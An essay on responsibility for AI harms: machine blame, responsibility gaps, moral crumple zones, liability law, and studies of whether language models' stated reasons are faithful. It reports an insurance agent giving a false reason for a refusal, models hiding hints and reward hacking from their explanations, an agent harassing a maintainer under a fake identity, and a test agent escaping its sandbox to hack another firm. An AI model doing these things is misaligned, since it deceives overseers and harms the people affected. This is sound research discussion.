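Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that responsible agents must be able to commit themselves, and that language models can't. A person who makes a promise understands it as their own and can later recognise that they have broken it. This requires that their thoughts mean something to them. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard can be mistaken, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only faulty, because its reading has meaning only for the people who use it. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. They calculate probabilities for possible next pieces of text and usually pick a piece partly at random, which Keshet does not count as choosing. A model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another, without treating either answer as binding.

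Randomness isn't choice, but it doesn't rule choice out, because the probabilities might reflect the model's reasons. Keshet's account of training is also incomplete, because it describes models that learn to predict human text and never sample their own outputs during training. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and they adjust it according to the answers' scores. This weakens the claim that models only reproduce patterns in human writing, though it doesn't prove that models have commitments. Keshet can still insist that nothing means anything to the model, and that behaving like a person wouldn't be enough to show otherwise. Gogoshin could reply that people can't inspect each other's commitments either.

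In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) bases a similar conclusion on how developers train models with human feedback. Each answer gets a single score that combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else. Sarma argues that a system built to maximise such a score will always treat one value as tradeable for another, whereas an agent governed by norms must treat some acts as forbidden and stop when it is about to commit one. When a plane's instruments contradict each other in a storm, a human pilot stops relying on them because carrying on would be impermissible, while the autopilot goes on calculating. For the same reason, Sarma thinks, an insurer's algorithm can't treat sacrificing a patient's welfare as forbidden.

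Sarma infers too quickly how a trained system works from how developers trained it. Natural selection also shaped human beings by something like a single measure, reproductive success, yet some people would refuse to torture anyone whatever the benefit. Training on one score might likewise produce a system that refuses certain acts outright. Sarma would call this an imitation of a norm, but training on a single score doesn't prove that it is only an imitation. Engineers can also add a separate check, such as one that blocks any refusal over a missing document if the document is in the file. Sarma has a better answer to this point, which is that such a check is only a rule, and no list of rules can anticipate every case.

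If Keshet and Sarma are right, machines are not blameworthy, but blaming them could still be useful. Altehenger and Menges point out that blaming someone who isn't blameworthy is usually unfair because blame hurts, but they think it doesn't hurt a machine.

### Deciding to hold machines responsible

A society could also decide to hold certain machines responsible without settling these disputes. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer, often to solve practical problems. A society can separate these, so it could make a machine subject to sanctions without giving it a vote or believing that it is conscious. The paper's precedent is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship that has caused harm and sell it to pay the victims if the owner doesn't appear. The rule exists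 because owners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies.

Leibo and colleagues apply the idea of blaming the system itself to an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner has died. If the agent causes harm, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software. These sanctions require a reliable way to identify the agent, perhaps through a public register. This requirement is one reason to focus, as Leibo and colleagues do, on long-running agents with memories rather than on the underlying models.

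The idea makes sense for an agent with money and no owner. The insurer's claims agent has no money of its own, and the claimant can easily find its owner, so there would be little point in suing it. The right to seize something also doesn't make it a fitting target of blame. Ships can be seized, for example, but few people would reproach one. Leibo and colleagues would consider the distinction between seizing and blaming pointless unless it made a practical difference, but it does for a claimant who wants an apology as well as the money.

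### Whom the blame protects

Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, warns that people who treat AI as a moral agent forget that it is a tool, built by people whose interests are often commercial. The more people humanise these systems, the more easily their makers can avoid responsibility. Wasserziehr sees this humanising even in everyday language, such as saying that chatbots "hallucinate".

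Altehenger and Menges agree that blaming a machine can distract people from the real culprit. They claim only that there is a reason to blame machines, which other reasons may outweigh, so they can accept that people should sometimes blame the company alone. They add that sometimes nobody else is blameworthy, in which case blaming the machine shields no one. But people usually can't know this until someone has investigated, and blaming the machine may make an investigation less likely. Their argument is more convincing when a situation calls for an immediate response. If the robot waiter ignores a customer and its designers are far away, a diner who objects on the spot can support the victim immediately and still complain to the designers later.

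Whether blaming a machine reduces the blame on a company seems to depend partly on how people express blame. Carro and Lagnado's participants, who rated each party separately, blamed a careless developer heavily even though they also blamed the AI. Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors had to divide a fixed total of fault, so any fault they assigned to the AI left less for the company. A claimant who is only venting anger can therefore blame the agent without blaming the insurer any less. If compensation depends on each party's share of fault, the claimant would do better to leave the agent out, because it can't pay.

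## Holding developers, deployers and operators responsible

A claimant who leaves the automated agent out of the complaint can still pursue the clerk who supervised it, the insurer that deployed it or the developer that built it. Some philosophers argue that when a machine acts on its own, it can be unfair to hold any of these parties responsible. If they are right, there are some harms for which someone should be responsible but nobody can fairly be held responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

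### The argument for a gap

The two standard versions of the argument come from Matthias, who wrote about learning machines in general, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, who wrote about weapons. Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The machine makes no targeting error. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, but none that could justify the killing. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Put together, the argument has four premises:

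1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it.
2. Nobody who builds or uses an autonomous learning machine has enough control over what it does.
3. The machine itself can't be responsible.
4. Someone ought to be responsible for the harm.

Taken strictly, the requirement of control excuses too many people. The driver with epilepsy who injured a cyclist during a seizure could not control the car by then, but had earlier chosen to drive. Philosophers call it *tracing* to follow responsibility for something a person could not control back to an earlier choice that they did control, provided they could have foreseen the risk. For the refused claim, that earlier choice was the managers' decision to let the insurer's software refuse claims, and they could easily have foreseen that it would sometimes refuse valid ones.

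Sparrow accepts this reasoning for weapons that are merely unpredictable. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts the risk that some shells will land off target. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible for its choices, and he compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

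The comparison with parents is weak, because parents don't send their grown children out to do a job for them. An employer is a closer comparison. The law often makes employers pay for wrongs that their staff commit at work, even though the staff make their own choices, but an employer can be liable without being blameworthy. The officer's blame depends on what the officer could have known beforehand. The officer is to blame for sending the aircraft if tests had shown that it sometimes attacked people who were surrendering, but tracing offers little support for blame if thorough tests had given no sign of this.

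The claim that nobody has enough control depends on how one describes what happened. Suppose that 1% of an insurer's claims end in a wrongful refusal. If it handles 100,000 claims, its managers can expect about 1,000 such refusals, though they can't say which claimants will suffer them. They chose to expose every claimant to that risk, even though they didn't choose to refuse any particular one. Matthias anticipates the reply that companies can predict how often a machine will fail, but he dismisses it too quickly. He writes in a note that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help to decide who is responsible. But a manufacturer that knew one in a hundred of its kettles would give someone a shock could not excuse itself by saying that it didn't know which.

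One of Matthias's own examples, a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, supports this point. Its designers accepted more false alarms so that it would rarely miss a cancer. Matthias concludes that they can't justly be held responsible for a false alarm if they made the system's limits clear. But they controlled the balance between the two kinds of error and can explain why they chose it, and their explanation may well be good.

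Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a truly autonomous robot would be different because its makers would have no say in what it did. If such a robot murdered someone, Champagne argues, it would not matter whether Disney or the Taliban had built it. That is hard to believe of any system that companies build now. In the Anthropic experiments described earlier, for example, the choice of training examples greatly changed how often a model misbehaved. Champagne says that nobody has yet built a truly autonomous robot, so the argument applies at most to future machines.

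Sparrow argues that the machine itself can't be held responsible, because holding someone responsible requires being able to punish them, and punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us to sympathy. If a robot could suffer like that, its destruction would matter as a soldier's death does, and there would be no point in sending robots to war to spare soldiers. Sparrow compares military robots to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders don't fully control them, but don't understand enough to be responsible themselves. The comparison explains how a responsibility gap could arise, though many people would blame whoever armed the child, which again traces responsibility to an earlier decision.

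### Does someone have to be responsible?

People often accept that nobody is responsible for a harm. Matthias gives the example of a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a 20-minute signal delay. If the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is at fault and society shares the cost. Sparrow thinks war is different because soldiers owe it to their enemies that someone can answer for each death, and the families of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He argues that an army that doesn't meet this obligation treats its enemies like vermin. Since he thinks nobody can fairly answer for an autonomous weapon's choices, he concludes that using one is unethical.

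Peter Königs doubts that responsibility gaps are much to worry about. An engineer or operator who was careless, reckless or malicious is blameworthy however autonomous the machine was. A gap can therefore arise only when everyone took proper care, so companies still have a reason to be careful. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* similarly holds that a gap doesn't necessarily exist and wouldn't necessarily be a problem if it did.

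Huzeyfe Demirtas makes a related point about a soldier who shoots an arrow into a war zone and kills someone. Demirtas argues that the soldier is not responsible for the death if he took all reasonable precautions, and that the same is true when an AI weapon unexpectedly goes wrong. Champagne objects that an arrow doesn't make decisions, and compares the AI weapon instead to the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, which is loaded with tiny cartoon cowboys instead of bullets. Champagne asks whether anyone would issue such a gun to the police. Probably nobody would, but the example supports Demirtas and Königs more than Champagne, because most people would blame a police chief who issued those guns if a cowboy shot a bystander.

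Champagne also argues that a responsibility gap must be a problem by definition, just as a calamity must be bad for someone. But if the word "gap" already implies a problem, Königs can say that some harms have no responsible party and deny that these are gaps. The disagreement would then be about which word to use. John Danaher thinks gaps can even be welcome, because a machine that makes tragic decisions, such as which of two patients to save, could spare people the anguish of choosing. This seems reasonable when every option is terrible, but an insurer that could have paid the claim did not face such a choice.

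The victims' needs explain most of the appeal of Sparrow's view. The claimant needs 10,000 dollars and a true explanation. Meeting those needs requires someone with a duty to respond, but it doesn't require anyone to be blameworthy.

### Companies had gaps before machines did

Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a responsibility gap as a case where people strongly feel that a harm calls for more responsibility than the leading theories can assign to anyone. By this definition, such gaps existed before learning machines. In March 1987, a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly 200 people drowned. An inquiry found that the company had been extremely sloppy, but the courts couldn't identify any individual whose fault was serious enough to match the disaster.

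A gap of this kind can also arise from voting. Da Silva discusses Philip Pettit's example of a committee in a firm, which adapts easily to insurance. Three managers must decide whether to deploy a claims agent. They agree to deploy it only if a majority thinks it is accurate, a majority thinks it is lawful and a majority thinks it is affordable.

| | Accurate? | Lawful? | Affordable? | Would deploy it? |
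|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Manager A** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Manager B** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Manager C** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each test passes by two votes to one, so the insurer deploys the agent even though all three managers think it should not. If the agent later cheats a claimant, each manager can truthfully say they opposed deploying it. Pettit would hold the company itself responsible. Tracing also helps, because the managers chose the voting procedure and could have taken a final vote on whether to deploy the agent.

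*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap from new AI systems is the older problem of collective action and "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to say who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, likewise connect the dispute to an old one about how much reactive attitudes such as resentment should matter in a theory of responsibility. They seem right that the philosophical questions are old, but AI makes a practical difference because an insurer can now issue thousands of refusals without an employee deciding any of them.

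Sometimes nobody can find the person responsible. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) drew on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to identify 20 conditions under which they think nobody can be held to account, however hard people try. They found 17 of the 20 in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent publicly attacked a volunteer who maintained a software project and had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it, though that person may have been blameworthy. Nguyen and colleagues accept that changing the arrangement itself can make accountability possible. Requiring whoever runs such an agent to register it would presumably be one such change.

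### Taking responsibility, and having too much of it

When nobody would otherwise be responsible for a robot's actions, a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for them in advance. Champagne and Tonkens propose this in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* and call it "blank check" responsibility. For example, a general might agree to take the blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon does.

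Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, rejects this proposal but defends a more modest one. People can consent to something just by saying so, and Kiener argues that certain people can similarly make themselves answerable for harm caused by an AI system, either before or after it occurs. An executive at the insurer could tell the claimant, "I will answer for this refusal", and would then owe the claimant an explanation.

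The modest version is more plausible because a promise can create a duty to explain, but it is odd to think that a promise can create guilt. David Enoch also believes that people can take responsibility, but he denies that they can choose to be blameworthy. Both proposals still depend on somebody volunteering to take responsibility, and a company has less reason to volunteer the more it has to hide.

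In later work, *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that responsibility was there all along, because a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault. The main example, from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. It would be callous for the driver to say that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes the family an answer, even if he can say only that he took care and that the accident was beyond his control.

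Many people involved with an AI system meet this condition. Suppose a self-driving car's software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear weather and speeds up. The owner has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly on wet roads. One day the car speeds up, the tyres slip and it crashes, though neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone. Kiener thinks the software's designer and the owner are both answerable, and the testers, safety consultants and regulators may be too. Someone who contributed less may have a weaker duty to answer, but they still have one.

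When many people could be held answerable, victims can't practically demand answers from all of them, and picking on a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that volunteers can help, because they give others permission to hold them answerable. An existing convention could also help: the insurer's name is on the policy, so it isn't arbitrary for claimants to start with the insurer, provided the insurer has to find out what the developer knows.

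David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgement. Even if Shoemaker is right about the word "answerable", the driver still ought to speak to the family, and that duty matters most to a claimant. Kiener adds that once a society has a fair way of demanding answers, it may not need to look for someone to blame, although an investigation may still find a party at fault.

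### The moral crumple zone

When many people could answer for a harm, the one closest to it often gets the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A *moral crumple zone* protects the technology and the companies behind it at the expense of the nearest human operator, who is blamed for something they could barely control.

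One of Elish's cases is the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that height because the automation usually did it, put the plane into a stall, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made mistakes, but attributing the crash to "pilot error" leaves out the decisions that put them in control with so little practice, just after the speed sensors had failed.

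Sparrow describes a similar difficulty for fighter pilots who rely on an AI system to label other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision whether to fire, but if the label is wrong, or even deliberately misleading, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible for the death. The clerk who saw an ordinary-looking reason about a missing document was in much the same position.

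It is fair to blame an operator only if they had the information, time and authority to act differently. Suppose the clerk receives 100 refusals in an eight-hour shift and a proper check takes 20 minutes. The clerk can then properly check only 24 of them. The insurer can still say that a human reviews every refusal, and can point to the clerk's initials on the file when one goes wrong. Some of the mock jurors described earlier similarly transferred the AI's share of fault to the user and not to the company that deployed it.

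A clerk who had the time, saw the document in the file and ignored it is still to blame. But the insurer's managers decided how many files each clerk would get, so they should have to show that a careful clerk could have done the job.

### What each precaution is worth

A forward-looking theory compares the parties by what holding them responsible would achieve. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each claim carries a 1% chance of a wrongful refusal that costs the claimant 10,000 dollars. The expected loss is then 100 dollars per claim. For each claim, the clerk can spend 40 dollars reviewing the decision and prevent 50% of the errors, the insurer can spend 10 dollars auditing the agent and prevent 60%, or the developer can spend 5 dollars testing the agent more thoroughly and prevent 70%.

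| Precaution | Cost per claim | Expected loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk reviews decisions | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Insurer audits the agent | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| Developer tests the agent | 5 | 70 | 65 |
| Testing and audits together | 15 | 88 | 73 |
| All three | 55 | 94 | 39 |

Each precaution is worth its cost when used alone, and the developer's testing is worth the most. The last two rows assume that each precaution prevents the same proportion of the remaining errors as it would of all errors if used alone. Testing leaves an expected loss of 30 dollars. Audits cost 10 dollars and prevent 60% of that loss, or 18 dollars, which leaves 12. The clerk's review would then cost 40 dollars and prevent only 6 dollars of loss, so it isn't worth adding.

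The table also shows the cost of the moral crumple zone. If all the pressure falls on the clerk, and the insurer and developer relax, the net gain is 10 dollars per claim instead of a possible 73. Someone who cares only about good effects therefore has a reason to leave the clerk alone, whether or not it is fair to blame the clerk.

If the developer's tests prevented less than 55% of errors, the insurer's audits would be the better single precaution. That could easily happen if the agent had learned the postcode pattern from the insurer's own records, which the developer might never have seen. The calculation also covers only one goal, preventing wrongful refusals, and a different party may rank first for another goal.

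Someone who thinks blame must be deserved will object that none of this shows who did wrong. The developer may be the easiest party to put under pressure and still have done nothing wrong. The law has two main ways of handling this objection.

### Paying with and without fault

Under a rule of negligence, a party is liable for a harm if it failed to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If a precaution only reduces the risk, the test compares its cost with the expected loss it would prevent. A developer that skips 5 dollars' worth of testing that would have prevented 70 dollars of expected loss is negligent by this test.

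Whether the clerk is negligent in skipping the review depends on what the others do. If nobody tests or audits the agent, the review costs 40 dollars and prevents 50 dollars in losses, so it is worth its cost. If the developer and insurer have both done their jobs, the clerk can skip it without being negligent. The rule therefore partly satisfies both theories, since it encourages worthwhile precautions and makes a party pay only if that party did something wrong.

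Under *strict liability*, a party pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. A society might want this rule for products like the robot dog Matthias imagines, which learns to gallop around a flat because this saves battery power, and one day runs into a small child. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each dog would earn its maker 20 dollars. Testing costs 5 dollars per dog and cuts the expected cost of injuries from 100 dollars to 30. Under either rule, the maker does better by testing. Under negligence, a maker that has tested pays nothing for the remaining injuries, so it earns 15 dollars per dog while families bear 30 dollars of harm. Under strict liability, the maker would also pay that 30 dollars, so it would lose 15 dollars per dog and wouldn't sell them.

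Strict liability also spares victims from proving that a company was careless when they have never seen its records. But it makes even careful companies pay for harm their products cause, and some may abandon useful products because they can't charge for all the good those products do.

Neither rule settles the moral question. Christian List proposes strict liability as a second-best solution for cases where the AI can't be responsible. Da Silva points out that if a company pays for a harm without being morally responsible for it, the gap in moral responsibility remains. That gap matters less to a claimant who wants money than to one who wants someone to admit wrongdoing.

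Both rules work badly against a party that can't pay. Suppose a small developer has 2 million dollars, and there is a 10% chance that a fault in its agent will cause 1,000 wrongful refusals, doing 10 million dollars of harm in total. The expected harm is 1 million dollars, so it would be worth spending 500,000 dollars on tests that would remove the fault. But the developer can't lose more than the 2 million it has, so its expected payment is only 200,000 dollars, and it saves money by skipping the tests. A clerk who could never pay 10,000 dollars is in a similar position, although the fear of losing a job may still make the clerk careful.

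When a developer can't afford to compensate people for the harm its system causes, a society can require developers to carry insurance or hold a richer party liable. For example, if an insurance company has to pay for the mistakes of an agent it uses to handle claims, it has a reason to demand proof of testing before buying the agent and to write a contract that lets it recover the money from the developer. Claimants can then complain to the company they know, and the developer still has a reason to prevent mistakes.

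Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, applies strict liability to harm caused when AI agents hire people online to carry out physical tasks. On the site RentAHuman, one agent advertised for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi at a club in Barcelona. Krook worries that an agent with a lawful goal could split a crime into harmless-looking errands, so that neither the user nor the hired workers intend any crime. Krook proposes strict liability for users and workers where the risk is common knowledge, and for developers where the harm is public or systemic. The proposal makes sense for developers, but someone who earns a few dollars for delivering a parcel usually can't pay much and can't see the whole plan, and could become another crumple zone.

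Insurance raises a further difficulty because the insurer keeps the money it refuses to pay. Suppose that only one in ten wrongly refused claimants challenges the decision, and that all who challenge it win. If a successful challenge costs the insurer only the 10,000 dollars it already owed, each wrongful refusal costs it 1,000 dollars on average, while paying the claim costs 10,000. Audits would then lose the insurer money, however well they worked. A 10-dollar audit would pay for itself only if the insurer expected each successful challenge to cost about 117,000 dollars, made up of the 10,000-dollar claim and about 107,000 in damages, penalties and lost business. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that it made a calculation of this kind. Many American states let courts award extra damages against insurers that refuse claims in bad faith, which can change the result, but a claimant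 first has to discover that the refusal was wrong.

### What the law does now

Courts and legislatures have mostly declined to treat a machine's independence as an excuse. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had bought tickets after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot said that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket, but the airline's policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The British Columbia tribunal that heard the case understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest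 and fees.

The Air Canada case is small and doesn't bind other courts, but it is a clear example of negligence by a deployer. The airline could have checked what its chatbot told people about fares, even though it could not have predicted that particular conversation.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This removes the simplest version of the responsibility gap argument from the state's civil courts. The law doesn't impose strict liability, since defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault.

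The European Union relies more on strict liability. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared responsibility for the use of AI*, notes that the EU revised its Product Liability Directive with AI in mind. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product and make manufacturers liable for harm from defects, without proof of carelessness. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to learn after sale. The directive's preamble adds that manufacturers who design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. This contradicts Matthias's view that a manufacturer can't justly be responsible for what its product has learned.

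The directive would probably cover the child whom the robot dog injured. It wouldn't help the insurance claimant, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. The claimant would have to rely on the policy and on national law. The EU had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault had caused a harm, but AIhub reports that the EU has since withdrawn the proposal.

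When several parties contribute to a harm, someone has to decide how much each should pay, a question Colorado's 2026 rule on dividing fault addresses. The division affects whether each party has a reason to take precautions, as the earlier numbers illustrate. Suppose that every wrongly refused claimant sues, and that the court awards 10,000 dollars in damages on top of the claim, which the developer and the insurer split in fixed shares. If the developer tests its agent, auditing costs the insurer 10 dollars and reduces the expected damages by 18, so the insurer gains from auditing only if it pays more than about 56% of the damages. If the insurer audits, testing costs the developer 5 dollars and reduces the expected damages by 28, so the developer gains from testing if it pays more than about 18%. A split of 60% for the insurer and 40% for the developer gives both a reason to act, but with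 an even split the insurer would spend 10 dollars on auditing to save 9.

Courts usually divide liability after the harm has occurred, based on who was careless, so a company that skips precautions can expect a larger share. Judges and juries also tend to ask who behaved worse, and that party may not be the one whose conduct would improve most under extra pressure.

Sometimes one company is both the developer and the deployer. Suppose a company in Europe is testing its own AI agent when the agent escapes from the test environment and hacks into another firm's computers. The company discovers this and reports it to the European Commission.

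In this case, the company built the agent, decided to run it and chose what it could reach. The case looks like a responsibility gap if one ignores those decisions and considers only the moment of the hacking, when nobody at the company wanted the agent to break in anywhere. One purpose of a test environment is to contain behaviour that nobody has predicted, so a developer can hardly say that it had no reason to expect such behaviour. Whether the company was negligent depends on whether it skipped safeguards whose benefits outweighed their drawbacks, such as cutting the agent off from the internet. On Kiener's account, the company owes the owners of the hacked computers an explanation even if it skipped no such safeguards.

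The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development that a company carries out before it puts an AI system on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. The company could argue that the exemption covers its test. If it won that argument, it would escape the Act's penalties, although the victims might still be able to sue under national law.

A forward-looking regulator also has to consider that, in this example, the company reported the hacking. A heavy fine might make other developers contain their agents better, but it might also discourage them from reporting escapes. The Commission could reduce that danger by penalising concealment much more severely than a promptly reported accident. A retributivist might agree for a different reason, because hiding a harm is a second wrong.

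## How far a system's stated reasons can be trusted

Investigators of a harmful decision are likely to start with the system's own account of it. In the insurance case, the agent refused the claim because of a postcode but gave a missing document as the reason. Researchers have tried to measure how often language models misstate their reasons in a similar way.

A language model can state its reasons before or after it answers. Before answering, it may write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, and developers train reasoning models to do this at length. After answering, it can explain its decision if somebody asks, as the claimant did. The chain of thought can affect the answer, because each part of the model's output depends on the text before it, but the later explanation cannot affect an answer already given.

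*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model falsely describing its own reasoning. Researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that it relied partly on shortcuts, such as a stored pattern for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits column by column and carrying, and didn't mention the shortcuts.

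### The planted-hint test

A stated reason is faithful if it correctly reports what drove the decision. Usually nobody knows for certain what drove a model's decision, so researchers plant a cause themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 498 multiple-choice questions and 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
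2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the model's stated reasons acknowledge the hint.

The *faithfulness rate* is how often a model's stated reasons mention a hint when that hint changed its answer. Suppose a hint changes 100 answers out of 500, and the model mentions it in 40 of those 100. The rate is 40%, and the 400 unchanged answers don't count. A model that followed only 20 hints and mentioned 8 of them would also score 40%, but it would leave the hint out of its stated reasons 12 times instead of 60.

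The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). When hints had changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. As Young recounts, Chen and colleagues also found that models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

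Young found higher rates of acknowledgement, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%, with 69.7% overall. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 75%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that the judge, another language model, counted more things as an acknowledgement. A second method of judging the same responses put the overall rate at 82.6%. The results depend so much on the set-up that none of these figures should be quoted as the rate at which models give their real reasons.

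Comparisons within the study are safer. Models acknowledged a hint 79.4% of the time when it was presented as information from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when it was presented as a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was presented as their own earlier answer.

The chain of thought also often reveals influences that the final answer omits. Using a cruder keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The claimant sees only the final answer, but an insurer that keeps the agent's chains of thought might find the postcode there even though the refusal letter never mentions it.

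Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. No short text can report everything that happens inside a network, so a model may leave out the hint and still describe part of its reasoning correctly. When they sampled 16 explanations for each question, one small model mentioned the professor's hint at least once in nearly 90% of cases. But the other two models did so in less than 50% of cases, and extra samples hardly increased mentions of hints hidden in formatting.

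Repeated sampling also overstates how reliably a model discloses what influenced its answer. A model that mentions a hint only 13% of the time will mention it at least once in 16 independent attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), but the claimant gets only one letter. Barez and colleagues reasonably hold that a faithful explanation may leave out most of the computation but must include every causally important factor. A hint that changes the answer is clearly such a factor, as is a postcode that costs someone 10,000 dollars.

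### Causes that nobody planted

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested decisions that resemble insurance claims much more closely than exam questions with hints do. They gave seven models pairs of applications for loans, jobs and university places that were meant to differ in only one respect, and looked for differences that changed the decision but did not appear in the stated reasons. In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application, giving a high debt-to-income ratio as the reason, and approved the other on the ground that good credit outweighed the same ratio.

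Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The effect is small, and someone reading a single rejection would have no reason to suspect it, because the applicant's debt was real and a sensible ground for refusal.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested for particular attributes, whereas Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, started from surprising behaviour and worked back to its cause. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collected 30 responses to each. A second model picked out something odd in the responses, then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to test which edits stopped the behaviour.

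In one case, a model had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* all 30 times, and the reason given in its chain of thought was that the show had been a big hit. The show was also first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it only 4 times out of 30.

Researchers asked models to explain answers that a hint had determined. On exam questions, the hint appeared in 9% of a small model's explanations and 38% of a much larger model's. When the hint was the user's own opinion about a personal dispute, it appeared in 1% of the small model's explanations and none of the large model's.

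Training improved the large model's explanations, which then mentioned the user's opinion in 61% of the cases where it had mattered, but also in 31% of the cases where it hadn't. After training, the small model's explanations mentioned it over 80% of the time whether or not it had made any difference, which is no more informative than never mentioning it. An insurer that trained its agent to report using postcodes could easily end up with an agent that reports using them when it hasn't.

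*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion with a different test. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The observers, which were also language models, saw a decision about one person, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and predicted the decision about a slightly different person. Across 18 models, seeing the explanation reduced the observers' prediction errors by 11% to 37%. A 30% reduction, for example, would raise an observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%.

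However, 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five observers. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, saying its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

By contrast, Karvonen and colleagues found that untrained models' explanations didn't help observers. They suggest the tasks explain the difference, since Mayne and colleagues used short profiles with a few standard fields, while their own cases were mistakes and oddities in open-ended conversations. An ordinary insurance claim is more like the short profiles, so the agent's explanations may well help a clerk predict most of its decisions. But a hidden reliance on postcodes is the kind of oddity Karvonen and colleagues were looking for, and the explanations are least likely to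 help there.

### When the written reasoning drives the answer

A model's chain of thought may be sensible and still have little effect on its answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this using questions that a model had answered correctly. They changed one step of its reasoning to something false, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, they concluded that the written reasoning hadn't determined it.

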